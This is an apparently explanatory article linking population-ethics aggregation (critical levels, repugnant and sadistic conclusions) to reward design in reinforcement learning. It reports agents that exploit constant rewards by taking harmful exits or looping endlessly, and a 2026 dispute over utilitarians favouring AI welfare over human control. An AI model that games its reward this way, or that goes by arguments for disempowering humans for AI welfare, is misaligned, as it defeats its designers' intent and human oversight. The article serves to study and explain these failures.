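# How Thresholds, Floors and Critical Levels in Welfare Aggregation Distort AI Objectives

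## Welfare levels, zero points and rewards

Welfare aggregation combines how well many lives go, or how well one life goes at many moments, into a single score. Economists use such scores to compare public policies, and philosophers use them to work out what makes one possible future better than another. Engineers do something similar when they give an AI system an objective, which is a quantity the system learns to maximize. This quantity is often a sum or average of many smaller scores.

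Anyone who sums welfare scores must decide where zero lies, how good a life must be before it counts as a gain, whether improvements for the badly off count extra, and how much weight later scores carry. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect how many people will live and how well, has studied these decisions since the 1970s. An engineer may make them without noticing, through a constant, a denominator or a cut-off date in the code.

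### Welfare levels and the zero level

A welfare level is a number for how well a life, or a stretch of it, goes for the one who lives it. Many writers call this "well-being" or "utility". Hilary Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that such a scale normally has to make differences comparable: the step from 2 to 6 must be twice as large as the step from 6 to 8. The Celsius scale has this property, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the scale's zero is just the freezing point of water. Adding up welfare across different numbers of people also requires a zero that isn't arbitrary.

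The zero level is the welfare level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Lives above it are worth living and lives below it are not. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) places it at a life with no good or bad components. If only pleasure and pain matter, that is a life containing neither. *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2005) instead counts a life as neutral if it is as good as one without any experiences. Both tests are thought experiments, and it is not obvious how to apply them to survey answers or health records.

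The location of zero also depends on what one thinks welfare consists of. Arrhenius gives the example of a life made up of a few happy days. A hedonist would find it worth living, but someone who thinks a good life also needs other things, such as friendship or achievement, might not. Arrhenius doubts that the main puzzles of population ethics depend on exactly where zero is set. This seems right, since those puzzles arise wherever one sets it, but an objective with particular numbers in it can be much more sensitive to the choice.

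### The total view and the average view

The total view ranks populations from best to worse by their summed welfare, N × Q, where N is the number of people and Q is their average welfare. The average view ranks them by Q alone. The two rankings are the same when every option contains the same number of people, but they can differ when a choice changes N.

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2024) uses examples in which a welfare level of 10 stands for a decent quality of life and a level of 1 for barely surviving in poverty.

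| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 101 people at 1 | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| Ten people at 10, plus 100 people at 1 | 110 | 200 | about 1.82 |
| Ten people at 10, plus one person at −1 | 11 | 99 | 9 |

Ten people at welfare level 10 have a total welfare of 100, and 101 people at level 1 have a total of 101. On the total view, the larger, worse-off population is therefore better. This is an instance of the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Lowering the welfare level of the larger population only raises the number of people needed, so at level 0.1 it takes 1,001 people to outweigh the original ten. As Sakamoto remarks, the problem arises even without almost infinite populations.

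The average view avoids this result, since an average of 10 beats an average of 1. But it implies what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding lives of negative welfare can be better than adding lives of positive welfare. Suppose again that there are ten people at 10, and that the only options are to add 100 people at 1 or one person at −1. Adding the 100 people lowers the average to about 1.82, even though their lives are all worth living. Adding the one person, whose life is not worth living, lowers it only to 9, so on the average view this is the better option. On the total view, adding the 100 people is better, because total welfare is then 200 rather than 99.

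The comparison between ten people at 10 and 101 people at 1 also shows that the total view's ranking can depend on a small change in the zero level. Suppose a second analyst agrees about every difference in welfare but places zero slightly higher, so that every score drops by k. The ten people now total 100 − 10k, and the 101 people total 101 − 101k. The smaller population ranks higher once k exceeds 1/91, or about 0.011. Measurements of welfare are unlikely to be precise enough to settle a disagreement that small. The required shift is so small because Sakamoto chose a number of people just large enough to make the point. With 1,000 people at 1, k would have to exceed about 0.91, which would remove most of the welfare assigned to the poorer lives. The average view gives the same ranking whatever k is, because both averages fall by the same amount. Greaves makes the general point that the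 total view is well defined only once somebody has chosen a zero.

### Where the questions come from

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion and gave it its standard form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It says that however excellent the lives of ten billion or more people are, some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided this conclusion without some other unacceptable implication, but never found one that satisfied him. Arrhenius coined the term "sadistic conclusion" in 2000, while criticising a compromise between the total and average views that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed. In Arrhenius's example, one person has a welfare level of 100, and Ng's formula ranks adding one person at −1 above adding two people at 1. Arrhenius later proved that no ranking based on welfare alone can meet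 a short list of reasonable conditions and avoid every conclusion of this sort.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* calls the problem "one of the cardinal challenges of modern ethics" and sorts the replies to it into eight groups, one of which is to accept the conclusion. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, a growing number of ethicists accept it. In AI research, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) lists the repugnant conclusion as a problem for an AI system whose objective is to maximise total well-being.

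### Rewards, returns and episodes

Most of the AI objectives discussed later come from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries out actions and learns from the scores that follow. The score at each step is called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because that brings in more reward.

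An episode is one run of a task, from its start to an ending state or a time limit. Return is the sum of rewards, usually discounted, over a run. To discount is to give later rewards less weight, and the discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight once more at each further step. With r for reward and γ (the Greek letter gamma) for the discount factor, the return from the start of an episode is

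r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by finishing sooner. If the discount factor is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if it is 1, all rewards count equally.

Murphy also observes that the length of an episode is often not fixed in advance. A conversation with a chatbot may be short or long, depending partly on the user's replies and partly on what the chatbot does. Greaves points out that an ethics for a fixed population is enough until a decision affects who is born or how many people are born. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding point comes when the agent's actions change the number of steps over which rewards are summed. The choice between total and average welfare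 also has a counterpart, since Murphy replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward for a task that could go on forever.

For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a clear summary, there is no simple rule for scoring the output. Developers instead train a reward model on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. In the usual set-up for language models, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of one prompt and one complete answer. The reward model gives the full answer a single score, and the discount factor is usually 1.

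### One general formula

A single formula covers most of the choices described so far:

value = sum over individuals and times of weight(t) × [g(welfare) − c]

The constant c sets the critical level, which is the welfare level at which adding a life makes the outcome neither better nor worse. When g leaves welfare unchanged, c is the critical level itself. Otherwise c is g applied to the critical level, as Blackorby and colleagues write it. If every option has the same number of terms with the same weights, c subtracts the same amount from each option's value and cannot affect the ranking. If the options differ in the number of terms, c can determine which option ranks higher, as the small shift k did in Sakamoto's example. Views that rank populations in this way are called critical-level theories, and they usually set the level above zero.

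With real people, it also matters how often the formula subtracts c. Blackorby and colleagues insist on measuring welfare over a whole lifetime, so that each person has one number and c is subtracted from it once. If an analyst instead entered each year separately, with a c of 2, every further year that scored 1 would lower the sum by 1, and the objective would rise if the person died sooner. When c is subtracted only once per lifetime, cutting short a life that is still going well lowers the sum. In reinforcement learning, the terms are steps, and a constant is normally applied at every step.

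The function g determines how much improvements for the badly off count. If g(welfare) equals welfare, a one-unit improvement counts the same for everybody. If g rises steeply at low levels and flattens at high ones, improvements for the badly off count for more. For example, g could be the square root, for lives at or above zero. Raising someone from 1 to 4 would then add as much to the sum as raising someone else from 9 to 16, although the first gains 3 units and the second gains 7. If g is completely flat above some level, that level becomes a floor, and gains above it add nothing to the sum.

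The last part, weight(t), covers both discounting and the horizon, which is the time after which the weight is zero. In reinforcement learning, the weight at step t is the discount factor raised to the power t. *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) gives an economic version, which multiplies each person's transformed lifetime welfare by a power of the discount factor that depends on their date of birth, so people born later count for less.

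The total view is the special case in which c is 0, g leaves welfare unchanged and every weight is 1. The average view also divides by the number of people, which makes the existing average an implicit critical level. Some rules do not fit the formula at all, such as the view that no quantity of small benefits can make up for the worst suffering. That view needs a different kind of ranking, because when every term is finite and the weights are equal, enough small gains above the critical level will outweigh any single loss.

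### Three kinds of case

Objectives of this general form turn up in three settings, and arguments that hold in one may fail in another.

- Some objectives score the welfare of real people, as when a system ranks aid packages by the summed welfare of everyone who will live under them.
- Others average over users who can leave, as when a company trains a recommendation system to raise satisfaction per active user.
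- Others again run over time steps or tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write), as in CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart runs off its track.

Blackorby and colleagues give prenatal care and aid to developing countries as examples of policies that change the size and make-up of a population. The arguments of population ethics apply directly to these policies, since the numbers stand for lives and a bad ranking can do harm. When a user leaves a service, the objective stops counting that person's welfare, but the person still exists and their welfare may go up or down. In CartPole, a reward of 1 marks a time step, not a life barely worth living, so there is nothing repugnant about an agent that collects a great many such rewards, which is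 exactly what its designer wants. In all three settings, the system's choices can change how many terms go into the sum or the average.

### What counts as a distortion

Here, an objective is distorted when it ranks outcomes in a way that its designers did not intend or would not endorse. This definition does not depend on which view in population ethics is correct. For example, summing welfare can rank 101 people in poverty above ten who live decently. That ranking is a distortion if the planner summed welfare in the hope of ending poverty, but not if the planner has thought about the total view and accepts the repugnant conclusion.

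Every setting of c, g and weight(t) takes a position, so designers have no neutral default to fall back on when in doubt. Leaving out c sets it at zero, and *Population Ethics* accordingly treats the total view as a critical-level theory with a level of zero. Leaving out g means that a unit of welfare counts for no more in a miserable life than in a comfortable one. If all times are weighted equally, the sum over an endless series of steps may have no finite value, which is one of the reasons Murphy gives for using a discount factor below 1. Blackorby and colleagues reject that reason in the case of human welfare. They argue that the universe will not last forever, so the sum is finite anyway, and the well-being of future generations should count in full.

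## Critical levels for adding lives

A designer who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion can set c above zero. Critical-level utilitarianism does this and otherwise leaves the total view as it is. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson put the theory forward in 1984 and later developed it with Walter Bossert. To score a population, they subtract the critical level from each person's lifetime welfare and add up the results:

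value = sum over people of (welfare − c) = N × (Q − c)

N is again the number of people and Q their average welfare. If c is 2, a person with welfare 10 adds 8 to the value, and a person with welfare 1 subtracts 1. Defenders of the theory agree that the person with welfare 1 has a life worth living, but they deny that adding another such life makes the world better.

### The defenders' case

Blackorby and colleagues treat what is good for a person and what makes an outcome better as separate questions. The total view uses the zero level to answer both, so adding any life with the slightest surplus of good counts as a gain, and enough of these gains outweigh anything else. Defenders of a positive critical level see no reason why the critical level should equal the zero level.

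They also have an argument about people whom a decision does not affect. Greaves explains that on a critical-level theory, the value of adding a person depends only on that person's own welfare, whereas on the average view it also depends on everyone else's. On that view, adding someone at 5 improves things if the other people who ever live average 4, but makes things worse if they average 6. Parfit objected that research into ancient Egypt would then bear on whether to have a child today. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson formalized this thought as the condition that how well the dead fared should not affect the ranking of the options open now. They proved that, given some standard assumptions, this condition leads to critical-level principles. The condition is also practical, because a planner comparing aid packages can ignore everyone the packages don't affect.

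### How the repugnant conclusion comes back

With c = 2, the ten people at 10 in Sakamoto's example score 10 × (10 − 2) = 80, and the 101 people at 1 score 101 × (1 − 2) = −101. Adding more people at 1 lowers the second score further, which blocks the repugnant conclusion in its original form.

The same problem returns just above the critical level. A population of 801 people at 2.1 scores 801 × 0.1 = 80.1, which is higher than the score for the ten. Greaves uses the name "Weak Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population, however good, there is a better one that is very large and in which nobody is more than barely above the critical level. How bad this is depends on what a life at the critical level is like. If it is only a little less bleak than bare survival, adding a critical level is little improvement. If it is a fairly good life, Greaves thinks the result may not be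 counterintuitive.

The high critical level that this seems to favour would count more lives worth living as losses. With c = 5, adding 100 people at welfare 1 changes the value by 100 × (1 − 5) = −400, while adding one person at −10 changes it by −10 − 5 = −15. The theory therefore ranks creating one miserable person above creating 100 people whose lives are worth living, which is the sadistic conclusion.

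| Critical level | Score of ten people at 10 | People just 0.1 above the level who outscore them | Added lives at 1 that are worse than one added life at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 120 | 1,201 | no number |
| 0 | 100 | 1,001 | no number |
| 2 | 80 | 801 | 13 |
| 5 | 50 | 501 | 4 |
| 8 | 20 | 201 | 3 |

A designer can set the critical level higher or lower, but every positive level causes both problems in some form. Some theorists replace the single level with a range, which leaves some options unranked.

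A positive level also conflicts with what Greaves calls the Mere Addition Principle. According to this principle, adding people with lives worth living does not make an outcome worse, as long as everyone else fares just as well. With c = 2, adding 100 people at 1 to the ten people at 10 lowers the value from 80 to −20. An empty world scores 0, so the theory ranks a world of these 110 people, all with lives worth living, below a world in which nobody ever lives.

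In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) mention a further drawback that they consider arguably worse than the repugnant conclusion. For any population, however miserable, some population of lives worth living counts as worse. Arrhenius named this the strong sadistic conclusion. With c = 2, ten people at −100 score −1,020, and 1,021 people at 1 score −1,021.

A negative critical level has the opposite fault. With c = −2, adding a life at −1 raises the value by 1, although the life is bad for the person living it. A population of 121 people at −1 therefore ranks above ten people at 10, by 121 to 120. The sadistic conclusion also follows, because adding 100 people at −1 is worth 100, while adding one person at 10 is worth only 12. Zero is the only single critical level that avoids the sadistic conclusion.

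A system could still have a negative critical level by accident. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and lives rated below 2 are not worth living. An objective that sums the raw ratings counts adding a life rated 1 as a gain. Measured from the true zero, a rating of 2, its c is −2.

A critical level of 2 ranks populations exactly as the total view would if its zero were set 2 points higher. An observer who saw only the rankings could not tell whether the designer had adopted a positive critical level or had a demanding standard for a life worth living. The difference matters for the charge of sadism because, under the demanding standard, lives at 1 are bad for the people who live them, and preferring one bad life to a hundred bad lives is not sadistic.

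### Accepting one conclusion or the other

Some philosophers keep c at zero and accept the repugnant conclusion. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a short joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, gives them some support. Its signatories agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in the field.

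The statement does not claim that the conclusion is true. Spears (2021), one of the signatories, explains that they agreed for different reasons. Some believe the conclusion, some are unsure but think it would be no great problem if it were true, and some think it makes no sense. John Broome, whom Greaves lists among the critical-level theorists, also signed. A designer can therefore cite the statement against the claim that c = 0 is absurd, but not as advice to set c at 0.

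Readers of Spears's summary objected that the paper contained little argument and relied on its authors' standing. One asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent people would not sign the opposite statement. Spears replied that the paper takes a substantive position, and that joint statements are common in fields that advise on policy. The objection is fair, since a list of names cannot show that 101 people at welfare level 1 are better than ten at level 10. The statement more effectively challenges the field's habit of rejecting a theory as soon as somebody derived the repugnant conclusion from it.

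Another defence of the total view is that a life near zero may be better than people imagine. People who hear "barely worth living" may picture someone close to suicide, whose welfare could be far below zero. Many people who lived through great hardship wanted to go on living. If their lives were near zero, the huge population in the repugnant conclusion is less wretched than it sounds, though still in poverty on Sakamoto's scale.

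Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has defended the opposite choice in a series of online posts, rejecting the repugnant conclusion and accepting the sadistic one. If adding a life at 1 makes things slightly worse, and small losses add up, then some number of those additions must be worse than one large loss. Adding nobody, when that is an option, scores 0 and is better than both −15 and −400, so no one has to create the miserable person. The sadistic conclusion matters to the choice only when every option adds someone. This is a good reply to the word "sadistic", but it will not persuade anyone who accepts the Mere Addition Principle, because they deny that adding a life at 1 makes things worse.

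The known way to avoid both conclusions is unattractive. Greaves describes Geometrism, which Theodore Sider devised in 1991 as a counterexample, not as a serious proposal. It ranks everyone with positive welfare from best off to worst off, and each person's weight is the previous person's divided by a constant r. If r is 1.5, the weights are 1, 0.67, 0.44 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 3. A population in which everyone has welfare 1 therefore never scores above 3, however large it gets, though adding a life worth living always raises the score.

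The problem is that the best-off people count most. In Greaves's example, Jim is at 100 and Bob is at 20, which scores 100 + 20/1.5, or about 113. Putting both at 65 would raise their total welfare from 120 to 130 and make them equal, but lower the score to about 108.

### Large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view, which has no constant to set, seems to avoid the choice of c only if we ignore most of the world. They use "background population" to mean everyone who exists regardless of what we choose, including past people, present people whom the choice does not affect, animals, and any aliens.

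Suppose the background contains B individuals with average welfare m, and an option adds N people whose welfare sums to T. The average over everyone is

(mB + T) / (B + N) = m + (T − mN) / (B + N)

T − mN is the score that critical-level utilitarianism gives the option when c equals m. If B is much larger than N, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the highest T − mN also has the highest average. The average view then ranks options as critical-level utilitarianism would, with the background's average welfare as the critical level.

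On their own, Sakamoto's ten people at welfare 10 have a higher average than the 101 people at 1. If we add 10,000 people whose welfare averages 0 to each population, the overall average is 100/10,010, or about 0.00999, with the ten and 101/10,101, or about 0.01000, with the 101. The average view then ranks the larger, worse-off population higher, as the total view does.

Tarsney and Thomas are mainly interested in how this affects arguments about the far future. In one example, ten billion people exist at welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another creates new people at 1.5. Without a background population, the first option is better on the average view, however many people the second creates. But with a background of a trillion beings whose welfare averages 0, and 100 billion new people in the second option, the first option gives an average of about 0.02 and the second about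 0.14. Someone who holds the average view may therefore have much the same reason as a total utilitarian to care whether a large future population comes to exist.

They prove similar results for other theories that do not add up separate contributions. Variable value theories, which behave like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones, also move towards a critical-level theory. Several egalitarian theories move towards prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving extra weight to the badly off.

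How large the background must be for these results to hold depends on the options. The results also do not settle how the other theory ranks two options that the critical-level theory ranks as equal. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is at least much larger than the present human population, pointing to the trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects alive at any time in recent history. But they also quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10³² human lives, and a background of quintillions of insects is small compared with a future of that size.

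Nobody chose the resulting critical level, either. If most animals have lives worse than nothing, m is negative, and the average view implies that it is better to add people with bad lives as long as those lives are less bad than the average. Tarsney and Thomas warn that agents with non-additive values may be open to a new kind of manipulation. An AI system that maximised an average could have this weakness, since anyone able to add beings to the background could change how the system ranks its options.

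### The 2026 dispute over AI welfare

If AI systems can have welfare, they could make up most of the terms in the welfare sum, because software is easy to copy. In September 2026, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers, that this makes total utilitarians at AI companies a danger to humanity.

Utilitarians count equal welfare equally, whoever has it, so if AIs are sentient, their welfare counts as much as ours. AIs might also be capable of far more pleasure than humans, exist in far greater numbers, and produce more pleasure per watt. If so, the total view would favour giving AIs all the resources and humans none.

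Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse human extinction, but he worries about the trade-offs they might make. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of society, developers who believed this would prevent an enormous amount of AI happiness might release AIs capable of taking control and accept some risk of extinction. Hendrycks wants the government to block the influence of such "insider threats" once AI research depends less on human talent. He recommends replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, a theory in which each individual weights the welfare of others by how closely connected they are.

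In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) describes a more gradual danger, in which utilitarians at AI companies persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing and so provide an ethical pretext for putting human needs second. Torres spent ten years in the movement that the article criticises, and says its aim was always a cosmos run by digital beings.

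Their evidence about motives is weaker than their reasoning about the theory. Hendrycks cites one person's estimate, from the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement close to utilitarianism, but these personal ties are poor evidence of the leaders' views on population ethics.

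Torres quotes Elon Musk, who called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, and a former xAI employee who welcomed a "worthy successor". Neither speaker mentions welfare in these remarks. Hendrycks treats people who want to maximise intelligence or energy use as a separate group, and a critical level does not affect their position because they are not adding up welfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the people under criticism, stated his views in November 2026 while answering a different article, an Axios report that some Anthropic staff think AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimate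 government or people's right to decide for themselves. Someone who means this is not simply maximising total welfare, since they would not accept any gain in welfare as a reason to override a democratic decision. Amodei does favour letting AI carry out many tasks from start to finish, and Axios stood by its report.

Joe Carlsmith wrote about AI welfare in *The stakes of AI moral status* (2025). Sibarium's *'Suicidal Compassion'* (2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, identifies him as an Anthropic philosopher who works on the document used to train Claude's values. Carlsmith thinks near-term AIs might well be conscious, and compares the risk of mistreating them to past failures to recognise who matters, including slavery.

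The same essay also discusses the opposite mistake. Carlsmith imagines somebody saving two teddy bears instead of a child from a fire, and warns that a "false and sloppy view" of AI moral status could raise the risk of rogue AIs killing all humans. Carlsmith is therefore closer to Torres's concern than one would expect from Torres's description of the field, although the two disagree about how seriously to take AI consciousness.

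Members of an effective altruism forum answered Hendrycks in a discussion titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and argued that a utilitarian can support human control because AIs may have no welfare, or negative welfare, or may fail to build a good future. The commenter also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it has an unwelcome result, and said slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. Another commenter reported that the paper setting out Eigenism gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

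The point about negative welfare matters because a trillion suffering AIs would be a catastrophe on the total view. But these replies are mostly about what is likely to be true of AIs, so they don't refute Hendrycks's conditional claim that if AIs were much happier and more numerous than humans, and resources were too scarce for both, the total view would favour the AIs.

### A trillion AIs and eight billion humans

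A critical level can settle part of this dispute. For example, suppose one future contains eight billion humans at welfare 50, and another contains a trillion AIs and no humans.

| Population | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion humans at 50 | 400 billion | 384 billion |
| A trillion AIs at 1 | 1,000 billion | −1,000 billion |
| A trillion AIs at 100 | 100,000 billion | 98,000 billion |

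If the AIs each have a welfare of 1, they score higher than the humans when the critical level c is 0 and lower when c is 2. The ranking at c = 0 is the repugnant conclusion with AIs as the larger population, and a critical level of about 0.61 is enough to reverse it.

A trillion is not an absurdly large number. Carlsmith estimated in 2025 that the world's stock of advanced AI chips had roughly the computing power of four million human brains and was growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of a trillion brains in about 15 years. However, Carlsmith doubts that the growth can last, and computing power doesn't measure how many individuals have welfare.

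If the AIs are at 100, a critical level below 50 doesn't change the ranking, because the AIs are both better off and more numerous. Raising c above 50 would make human lives count as losses. The AIs also rank higher on the average view if the two populations are compared alone, since 100 is more than 50. Hendrycks's argument is about blissful AIs, so adjusting c can't answer it. A reply could instead give up impartiality, as Eigenism does, or adopt a rule against disempowering people even for the sake of a better outcome. Greaves notes that many moral theories include such constraints alongside a ranking of outcomes.

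The example also assumes that humans and AIs cannot share the world. Hendrycks discusses a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which AIs with a very high capacity for welfare receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Suppose AI welfare is proportional to resources and the human share can support all eight billion people at a welfare level of 50. With c = 0, sharing reduces the trillion blissful AIs' total welfare by 10 billion units and preserves 400 billion for humans, so it is better on the total view. If the AI population were more than 40 times larger, the AIs would lose more than 400 billion units by giving up the same 0.01%, and giving them everything would be better on the total view. Hendrycks's suspicion of the compromise is therefore reasonable for a future on a cosmic scale, where the AI population could be much more than 40 times larger.

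A positive critical level also makes it important to decide what counts as one AI. Suppose a model runs ten conversations at once, with a combined welfare of 10. The total view gives the same score whether this is one individual at 10 or ten individuals at 1. With c = 2, the single individual scores 8 and the ten score −10. For humans the count is rarely in doubt, but a developer could change an AI system's score by counting its copies differently.

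The welfare number is even less secure. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary development decisions can manufacture or suppress evidence for AI welfare, and that no independent test can show whether a measure of it tracks anything real. In the example with c = 2, the trillion AIs overtake the humans once their measured welfare rises from 1 to about 2.4. A developer might produce a rise of that size by training a model to describe its existence a little more cheerfully, without making any AI better off.

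## Constant rewards when an episode can end early

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant once for every life. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often do something similar by adding a constant to the reward at every step. A positive constant, called a survival bonus, favours long episodes, and designers use it to teach robots to stay upright. A negative constant, called a step penalty, favours short episodes and teaches an agent not to waste time. Either one can backfire if the agent can change the episode's length in a way the designer did not anticipate.

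### What the constant does to the return

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the designer adds b to the reward at each of them. Without discounting,

new return = old return + b × T

If every episode has the same length, b × T is the same whatever the agent does, so no ranking changes. Rankings also stay the same in the usual set-up for language models, because each answer gets a single score and b is added only once. If the agent's actions affect T, a positive b favours actions that lengthen the episode, and a negative b favours actions that shorten it. When T depends partly on chance, b is multiplied by the expected number of steps instead.

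Adding a constant b to the reward at every step is the same as subtracting a critical level c = −b from each one. Under a step penalty of 1, another step raises the return only if its other rewards total more than 1. Under a survival bonus of 1, a step that would otherwise score −0.5 still raises the return.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, includes two exercises on adding a constant b to every reward. In the first, the task never ends, so the constant adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every situation the agent can be in, where γ is the discount factor. If b is 1 and γ is 0.99, every value rises by 100 and the best course of action stays the same, although a large constant can slow learning. The second exercise concerns an episodic task, such as running a maze. There the constant can change the best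 course of action, because an agent that leaves the maze sooner collects it fewer times.

The difference arises from how the textbook covers both kinds of task with one formula. It treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. A designer who adds b to the rewards normally leaves those zeros unchanged. If the designer added b to them too, the discounted return would again rise by b/(1 − γ) whatever the agent did, so the constant would not affect its choices. A survival bonus therefore encourages survival only because it stops when the episode ends.

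### A goal, an exit and a time limit

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 10 in 20 steps, reach a harmful exit in 3 steps, or wander until a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps. The designer has attached no reward or penalty to the exit. The table gives the undiscounted return from each option.

| Constant per step | Reach the goal (20 steps) | Take the harmful exit (3 steps) | Wander (100 steps) |
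|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −3 | −100 |
| −0.1 | 8 | −0.3 | −10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 100 |

With a constant reward of −1 per step, the harmful exit has the highest return. At −0.1 the goal has the highest return, and at 1 wandering does. The goal has the highest return whenever the constant is between about −0.59 and 0.125.

That range depends on details a designer may not know in advance. If the goal is 200 steps away and the time limit is long enough to reach it, a penalty of 0.1 per step gives −10 for the goal and −0.3 for the exit. A penalty that works on easy versions of a task can therefore fail on hard ones. If the goal stays at 20 steps but the time limit rises to 1,000, any bonus above about 0.01 per step makes wandering the best option. Adding a penalty of 10 for taking the exit would help, since at −1 per step the exit would then return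 −13 and the goal −10, but the designer would have to anticipate the exit.

Leaving the constant at 0 has a drawback too. In another of the textbook's exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, and after a while it shows no improvement. Without discounting, its return is 1 whether it escapes in 20 steps or in 20,000. The textbook mentions a reward of −1 per step as a common choice for mazes. This is safe in a maze with a single way out, because the robot can only stop the penalties by escaping.

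Constant rewards become a problem when an episode has a second exit. *Markov Decision Process*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, works through a small grid with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1, in which the agent sometimes moves in an unintended direction. With a reward of −0.04 per step, the agent takes a long route to avoid stumbling into the bad exit. Below −1.6284 per step, it heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. With any positive reward per step, it avoids both exits.

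Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result. They studied a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works, and defined its death as the point after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. They showed that this agent behaves as if death were a state with a reward of 0 for ever, although nobody specified that reward. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If the designer subtracts 1 from these rewards, so that they lie between −1 and 0, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from this idealised one. The theorem's logic is simple enough to carry over, though, because it only compares a sum of positive or negative numbers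 with zero.

### When people hand out the rewards

A survival bonus can also arise without anyone adding a constant. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) studies agents that learn from a person who watches them and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The software fits a reward function to these key presses, and the agent tries to maximise that reward.

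Human trainers tend to give more positive reward than negative. In two earlier experiments, one with the game Tetris and one with a simulated car, 45 of 46 trainers did so, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts. Even eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

If most steps earn approval, an agent can often find a loop of moves whose rewards add up to more than zero, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. With a discount factor of 1 and no time limit, repeating the loop forever brings an infinite return, while reaching the goal ends the episode with a finite one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may still be more than the trainer ever gives for reaching the goal.

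The researchers tested this on the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They had an agent learn from each of 19 reward functions, each fitted to a different trainer, at a range of discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 reward functions led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The researchers watched five of the agents that had learned at a discount factor of 1, and all five were repeating a loop of movements. Total reward per episode rose as performance fell, so the agents were succeeding at the objective they had been given.

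Trainers in the first experiment taught an agent that considered only its immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with a more far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained an agent live while it used the discount factor being tested. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 squares, which took at least 19 moves. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of trainers created at least one positive circuit. Among agents that valued future reward highly, those whose trainers gave mostly negative reward were more likely to reach the goal. Only seven to ten people trained agents at each discount factor, but the difference in success between the lowest and highest discount factors was far too large to put down to chance.

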